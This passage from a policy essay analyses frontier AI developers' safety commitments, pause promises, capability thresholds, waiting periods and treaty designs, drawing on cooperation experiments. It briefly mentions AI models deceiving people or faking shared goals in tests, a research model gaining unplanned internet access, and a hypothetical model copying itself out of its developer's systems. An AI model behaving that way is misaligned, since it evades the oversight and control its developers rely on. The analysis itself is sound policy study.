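The top row also applies to a developer that stops development at the trigger and resumes only when its safeguards work. With a four-month doubling time, this developer can set its trigger at 60% of the dangerous level instead of 12.5%. A promise to pause can therefore replace most of the safety margin. A developer that drops the promise without lowering its trigger has weakened its policy considerably.

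Slow tests cause the same problem as slow safeguards. An eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran would raise the factor from 8 to about 11.

Some evidence about real lead times comes from Anthropic, which published its first policy in September 2023 and activated the stronger safeguards described in it 20 months later, though it did not need them for most of that time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a more exact case. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. It met this goal on October 6, after seven and a half months and ahead of schedule. Other safeguards may take much longer. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". If that is right, no realistic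 margin would be large enough, and only the fallback would help.

The tests in Anthropic's first policy were supposed to leave a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold increase per year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, the margin would last about five.

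In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence, and it dropped the requirement. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the longer interval raises the factor from 8 to 13. The change may still have been sensible, because the developer also loses another three months when a rushed test misses a capability.

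### What three companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. But the strength of these promises varies, and the wording has changed at the leading companies:

| Developer | Early promise if safeguards aren't ready | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
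| Anthropic | Pause deployment and development as needed | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model whose risk is still "critical" after safeguards | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while developing a model at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols | Conditions for halting both remain |

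OpenAI's two versions may require the same thing, because a company without adequate safeguards could keep the newer promise only by stopping. But the newer version does not mention stopping, and OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind's promise was weak from the start because the company could choose another measure instead of a pause.

Google DeepMind has also changed what it tries to measure. In 2024, a model reached one of its thresholds if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model reaches the threshold if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is closer to what people fear, but testing the model can't show how many attackers there are or what they would do, so a tester would have to estimate both.

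All three companies have made some of their promises conditional on what their rivals do. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

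Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good. Neither commitment applies if a close competitor is careless or reveals too little for others to judge its precautions. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

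Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals resembles the strategy of Hilbe and colleagues' conditional cooperators and has the same weakness. If every developer made this promise, they could all wait for one another to be careful first. Shared evaluations would help, because Anthropic can't have strong evidence about its rivals' safety unless someone provides it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk reports justify going ahead. If the case for doing so depends heavily on the risk that rivals already pose, the board and a trust that helps govern the company must also approve. These checks are useful, but everyone involved in the decision is part of Anthropic's own governance.

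### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model that was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards in place. Anthropic promised that if it could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. Version 3, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

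Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, and the company's own doubts made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required for more capable models. Anthropic could have redefined those safeguards to make them easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

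The company also credited the old policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous requests about biology, and said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes a further justification. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for AI research, while admitting that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. An incentive can distort a decision most when the decision is subjective, though this doesn't show that it affected this one.

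By then Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and supported the new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees presenting the policy as an explicit commitment and inviting people to hold the company to it. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks whether Anthropic benefited from other people's reactions to promises it later abandoned. Karnofsky is right about what the old text allowed, but this does not help people who relied on what employees told them.

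In 2024, Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would free a company from its commitments if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. A company that didn't know what its rivals were doing would still have to keep its commitments. Version 3 reverses that default, so Anthropic can now carry on unless it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or adequately careful.

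### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is also met if the pace of progress is expected to double, so it can take effect before a dangerous model exists. This shortens the delay between trigger and response.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. On October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but that this was uncertain.

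It is unclear whether the declaration was early or late. METR calculated from Anthropic's private August report that progress was already 1.97 times as fast as before. It thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. If it had, the declaration came 118 days late, which is about how long capability had recently been taking to double. On November 6, after reading METR's public report, Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

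Anthropic had revised the threshold on July 8, a week before the date covered by its August report. The revision excluded a case in which AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress does not accelerate. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that such a trend might not lead to the further acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. It disclosed the change in the policy itself and in its *Risk Report* (2026), and it still declared the threshold met four months later, but it made the change when it was already close to the threshold.

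The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development that AI systems check for suspicious behaviour, and systematic tests of how its models behave. The plans also include searching for weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic had strengthened that search by October, so at least one measure was ready in time. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner points out that it did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

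Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down on its own. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was meanwhile calling for a slowdown. These positions are consistent, because a player in a threshold game can want everyone to hold back and still see no point in doing so alone.

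The declaration also fits the argument about incentives. A company has less reason to deny meeting a threshold if meeting it requires little action, so Anthropic may give earlier and more honest warnings under version 3. Those warnings are useful to rivals and governments if they act on them, but the policy guarantees less action by Anthropic itself.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, after both the finding about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell whether the finding alone would have led to the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause from September 20 to October 1 in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.

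These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals to agree, but not that it would stop for nine months. If capability doubles every four months, it grows only about 8% in two weeks. A short pause can be enough to repair a test environment, but building a difficult new safeguard takes much longer.

### The dispute over conditions

Defenders of if-then commitments say that nothing stricter was politically possible. In 2023, few politicians or executives were willing to slow AI down, but some would promise to act if it became dangerous. Defenders add that a pause at that time would have prevented little harm, because the models were weak, and would have delayed safety research that needed more capable models.

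Critics reply that a condition lets people support safety without doing anything yet. When the condition is nearly met, they face the same sacrifices as before and have new reasons to doubt the evidence. Some critics prefer measures that take effect immediately, such as making developers liable for harm or limiting the construction of data centres. Defenders answer that politicians have shown little willingness to slow AI down in those ways either.

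Other critics propose retroactive commitments, in which people ask what they would have accepted a few years ago as a reason to stop, and act on that answer now. In 2020, many might have named an AI system that deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done both in tests, and development has continued.

This argument is good evidence that people get used to warning signs, but the old thresholds were not necessarily right. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that called for more testing, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it first considered, did not require those safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger security standard, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the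 standard had to cover. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that this risk hardly affected the dangers in question. Either change could have been an honest correction, but a company that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard could give the same kind of explanation.

The delay calculation also weakens the argument that making commitments conditional helps persuade doubters. Doubters can easily agree to act once a model is plainly dangerous, but under the illustrative numbers, work has to start when models are at one-eighth of the dangerous level, and doubters may see no reason to spend money then. A trigger late enough for them to accept may not leave enough time for the work unless the developer also promises to pause, which is the promise Anthropic has weakened most.

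Defenders of if-then commitments have a better case on cost. If a dangerous capability never arrives, safeguards built for it may be wasted, and companies that pay for several false alarms will probably resist the next request. But waiting saves less when a safeguard helps against many dangers. Karnofsky's own example is strong security for model weights, which would be useful even against threats nobody has thought of yet.

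### Where the laboratory evidence applies

The experiments support the critics' worry that lost time can be impossible to recover. In Hurlstone and colleagues' 2026 game, some groups could not make up the lost time and reach full safety after the warning. The experiments also give reason to doubt promises, since most of Barrett and Dannenberg's players broke theirs when the range of possible thresholds was widest.

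None of this shows that acting on a condition is a mistake. In Zhou and colleagues' model, players who acted when the risk was low helped their groups, and those who waited until it was high harmed them, which favours an early trigger over a late one. Hilbe and colleagues' conditional cooperators also helped start cooperation, though they were responding to their partners' payments rather than to evidence of danger.

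The experiments did not test if-then commitments. Players could not make binding promises to pay more if the threshold turned out to be near. Those who received warnings had not known that any were coming, so it remains unclear whether people put off effort when they expect a test result. A company can also rewrite its threshold after a warning, which the players could not do.

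## Designs that bring action forward

A developer may delay action because it hopes others will do the work, because it fears being the only one to hold back, or because it is waiting for a test result. Most designs for earlier action remove only one of these reasons. They also have a downside if the danger turns out to be further off than people feared.

### Milestones

A milestone is an intermediate target with its own penalty. It discourages free riding, because a player who leaves the work to others may lose money soon instead of at the end of the game.

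Milinski and colleagues tested an interim target in 2011 with 57 groups of six. Each group again had to collect €120 over ten rounds, but players paid from one fund and had a second fund at stake. Rich players had €40 to spend and €60 at stake, and poor players had half as much of each. About half of the groups also had to collect €60 by the end of round 5. If a group missed that target, each later round brought a 20% chance of losing a tenth of both funds.

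| Group | Reached €120 without a milestone | Reached €120 with a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six rich players | All | All |
| Three rich, three poor | 60% | Two-thirds |
| Six poor players | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |

The milestone changed the timing of payments, which peaked in round 5. Significantly more of the poor and mixed groups had reached €60 by then. Rich players paid more in mixed groups than in all-rich groups, which made up for what the poor players held back.

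The effect on final success was smaller. Hurlstone and colleagues call it modest, and with so few groups it could easily be due to chance. Payments fell after round 5 and stayed low in the poor groups.

In the experiment, the rules imposed the early loss, but an AI developer that misses a security target in June may suffer no damage. The target is only a pledge unless someone fines the developer for missing it or withholds something the developer wants. If the danger proves distant, the developer will have paid for some safeguards too early, but this loss is small when the safeguards are useful anyway, as protection against theft is.

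### Making early effort count for more

Another way to discourage waiting is to make late payments less effective. Wicker (2025), in *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics*, tested this with 60 groups of five students. Each student had 36 units of money, worth 50 cents apiece, and could pay up to 4 units per round for nine rounds. A group that collected less than 90 units had a 70% chance of losing its savings. In half of the groups, each unit paid counted as 1.5 units in the first three rounds, 1 in the next three and 0.5 in the last three.

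| | All payments count equally | Early payments count more |
|---|---|---|
| Group's payments in rounds 1 to 3 | 27.7 | 38.4 |
| Group's payments in rounds 7 to 9 | 25.8 | 16.1 |
| Groups that reached the threshold | 53% | 63% |
| Average take-home per player | 13.1 | 14.9 |

Early payments rose significantly, but success differed by only three groups out of 30, which was not significant (p = 0.26). Players did take home significantly more (p = 0.02). Groups in both versions paid roughly 80 units in total, so students in the second version were no more generous, but each unit they paid had more effect.

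The same rule makes a late start harder to recover from. A group that paid nothing for three rounds could still reach 90 units, but only if everyone paid the maximum in all six remaining rounds. After four rounds without payments, the group could no longer reach the threshold. When payments counted equally, a group could wait that long and still succeed. A design that rewards early effort therefore leaves less room to respond to a late warning.

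Some AI safeguards may already work like this, since a monitoring system built for one model can protect its successors. For others, a government would have to supply the reward, perhaps through contracts or faster approvals. If an alarm then turned out to be false, taxpayers would have paid for the reward and developers would have done unneeded work.

### Triggers that accept false alarms

A developer that is waiting for proof of danger needs a different remedy, such as a trigger that takes effect when danger is merely likely enough. Suppose acting costs *c*, and would prevent a loss of *X* if the danger is real. If the probability of danger is *q*, doing nothing costs *q* × *X* on average. Acting is better when

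*q* > *c* / *X*

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. If a safeguard costs $100 million and the company would lose $2 billion without it, the company should act once the chance of danger reaches 5%. If everyone together would lose $20 billion, society would want the company to act at 0.5%.

This rule assumes that the company has no later chance to act. If it can wait for a test, the earlier comparison of waiting with acting now gives a break-even probability of *c* / (*c* + *d* × *X*), where *d* is again the chance that a needed safeguard comes too late:

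| Chance that a needed safeguard comes too late | Company's break-even probability | Society's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.5% |

A company that needs a long time to put safeguards in place should act on much weaker evidence than one that can respond quickly. Setting a safety margin below the dangerous level of capability also leads to earlier action, as does basing the trigger on a forecast.

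A sensible trigger will usually give false alarms. If a company acts whenever the chance of danger is 5%, 19 out of 20 alarms will be false. Twenty responses at $100 million each cost $2 billion, which equals the loss that the one correct response prevents. The company would break even, but after ten false alarms few executives would want to pay for another response. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

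On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level for hacking, confirming the August alarm. By acting before it was sure, the company gained at most a month. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the new controls would reduce profit margins and lengthen the wait for new models. OpenAI would have faced much the same drawbacks if Astra had fallen short of the Critical level, though the extra monitoring might have caught other problems.

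The weak point is that nobody can calculate *q* from past catastrophes, so a company that would rather not act at 5% can estimate 4%.

### Restrictions that stay until evidence lifts them

Under a trigger, development continues unless someone finds evidence of danger. If the rule instead stops development unless someone produces evidence of safety, a company waiting for information has a reason to get it quickly.

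OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

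Anthropic has adopted a narrower restriction, pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

None of the threshold experiments tested a rule like this, and it has serious critics. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected. Blocking the release of a dangerous model also doesn't stop thieves from stealing the research behind it.

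OpenAI's proposal partly answers this, because it applies during training as well as before release. Westover's other objection is harder to answer. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, with the reviewers' approval.

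Conversely, strict reviewers could hold back a safe model indefinitely if nobody knows what evidence would satisfy them, so the losses from a false alarm would have no upper limit.

### Fixed waiting periods

With a fixed wait, companies know the maximum delay in advance, and nobody has to judge whether a model is safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

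During the wait, researchers could still use older models. If capability doubles every four months and developers improve their models continuously, a 60-day wait means that the models helping with research are always 29% less capable than the newest ones. The same wait has more effect when progress is faster:

| Waiting period | Lag if capability doubles every 4 months | Lag if it doubles every 2 months |
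|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 15% |
| 60 days | 29% | 50% |
| 90 days | 40% | 64% |

This is a useful property, because a fixed wait becomes a stronger brake as AI speeds up AI research.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from wide ranges, and the model assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait.

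Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it up would gain about two weeks before the first of these points and four before the second. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks, and the real delay would probably be shorter because work continues during each wait.

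*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Under Lifland's model, this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research on better methods continues. But Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. So the delay may have done more good by allowing this work than by postponing dangerous capabilities.

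A waiting period can fail in less obvious ways. A developer could release many small improvements, each too minor to count as "significantly greater" capability. Anthropic's rule also lets safety researchers use a new model immediately, and some of what they learn about controlling models will help make better ones. If the danger isn't real, waiting delays the benefits of faster research, including those for medicine, by a few weeks or months.

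### Commitments that bind once enough others join

None of these designs removes the fear of holding back alone. A reciprocal commitment can, because it binds nobody until enough others have signed.

The economist Scott Barrett, who ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, uses the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to show how such an agreement can enforce itself. The treaty phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect only after at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It also restricted members' trade in the chemicals with outsiders, which Barrett argues made joining attractive once enough countries had joined.

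Suppose ten countries would each save €3 billion a year by staying out of a treaty, but each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider €0.5 billion a year. With four members, an outsider loses €2 billion to save €3 billion, so it stays out. With eight members, it loses €4 billion, so it does better to join. A member that left would face seven others and lose €3.5 billion, so nobody leaves. If the treaty binds only once eight countries have signed, the first signatories take no risk.

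The ozone treaty had an easier task because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals. A treaty on AI would also need something to withhold, such as advanced chips, computing services or access to customers. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, the commitment has to cover everyone who can build a model that dangerous, not just a majority.

Countries disagree less about false alarms under this arrangement than companies acting alone would, because a member that holds back unnecessarily does not fall behind the others. A false alarm still delays useful products for the public.

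Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, but thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks AI development would have to slow down for many years to make the risk very small. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs, which no treaty design can settle.

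Outside enforcement is simpler within one country because a government can bind all its developers at once. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports combining joint action by developers with government measures that change developers' incentives, and promises concrete proposals on pacing later.

By early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.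 If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

### Plans for when prevention fails

Mengesha argues that companies' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and say too little about what anyone would do after one. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's systems but be unable to improve itself. No company could handle this alone, and the company, its cloud provider and the government might all be discussing it for the first time.

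The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for responding to each one. A plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and the organisations would practise them together. Sensitive plans could stay confidential.

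Organisations that filed good plans might get lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Suppose a company would save $100 million by not acting, but thinks inaction has a 2% chance of costing it $2 billion. Its expected loss is only $40 million, so it does nothing. If outsiders had a 50% chance of noticing the failure, a bond of more than $120 million would make acting the better choice.

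The bond gives the company a new reason to deny that its trigger was met, so someone else has to decide whether it was. Mengesha also acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they can't carry out, or mistake having a plan for being ready. A false alarm would require whatever actions the plans called for, but a practice exercise would take far fewer resources and might reveal many of the same faults.

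Mengesha cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment in support and attributes the collapse of cooperation to players' doubts about what others would do. Those doubts are only part of the explanation, because beyond the dividing line a selfish player gives less even when sure that everyone else will cooperate. Sharing plans can reduce the doubts, but only a penalty or a narrower range can change the selfish player's incentive to give less.

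### A commitment between two developers and two states

Suppose two developers lead the field, one in each of two states. An agreement could combine these designs as follows, with invented figures:

| Design | Term |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal commitment | Nothing binds until both developers and both states have signed |
| Milestone | Within six months, both developers meet an agreed standard of security against theft |
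| Forecast trigger | Every three months, an independent evaluator estimates the chance that the next model will be dangerous, and both developers stop training at 5% |
| Restriction lifted by evidence | Training resumes when the evaluator accepts a safety case |
| Waiting period | Each new model waits 60 days before it helps with AI research |
| Enforcement | Each developer deposits $2 billion, which it loses if it breaks any term |

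The 5% trigger makes sense if a pause costs each developer $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost it $20 billion. Suppose a developer that secretly kept training would save the $1 billion and gain a lead worth another $500 million. It would risk losing its $2 billion deposit, so it would keep its promise if the chance of being caught and punished was above 75%.

Inspectors might manage that for a large training run, which uses a great deal of computing power. They would have more trouble noticing that a few researchers had used a new model before its 60 days were up. If this early use were worth $900 million to the developer and inspectors had only a 30% chance of catching it, the deposit would have to be more than $3 billion.

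Punishment also depends on whether states will penalize their own developers. If inspectors caught 90% of violations but a state excused its own developer half of the time, the chance of punishment would fall to 45%, and developers could gain by cheating. A neutral bank could hold the deposits, but someone would still have to decide when it should keep them, and a panel with equal numbers from each state could end in a tie. Choosing an evaluator raises a similar problem, because a Chinese developer might not accept an American assessor, or the reverse. OpenAI has rules on disputes and conflicts of interest for its outside assessors, but they cover only one company in one country.

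Even an honestly enforced agreement might collapse after repeated false alarms. Suppose the evaluator calls three pauses, each at an estimated 6% chance of danger. If the estimates are right and independent, there is an 83% chance that none of the pauses was necessary. The pauses will have cost each developer $3 billion, and both governments will hear from people who want to leave the agreement. If the evaluator's tests miss much of what the models can do, however, it might report 3% when the real figure is 6%, and nobody would pause.

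Even if the first two developers kept every term, a third could undo the agreement by catching up during a long pause and training the model they had agreed not to train. The two states could deny it chips, as the Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with outsiders, but this would work only if they controlled most of the supply and the developer didn't already have the chips it needed.
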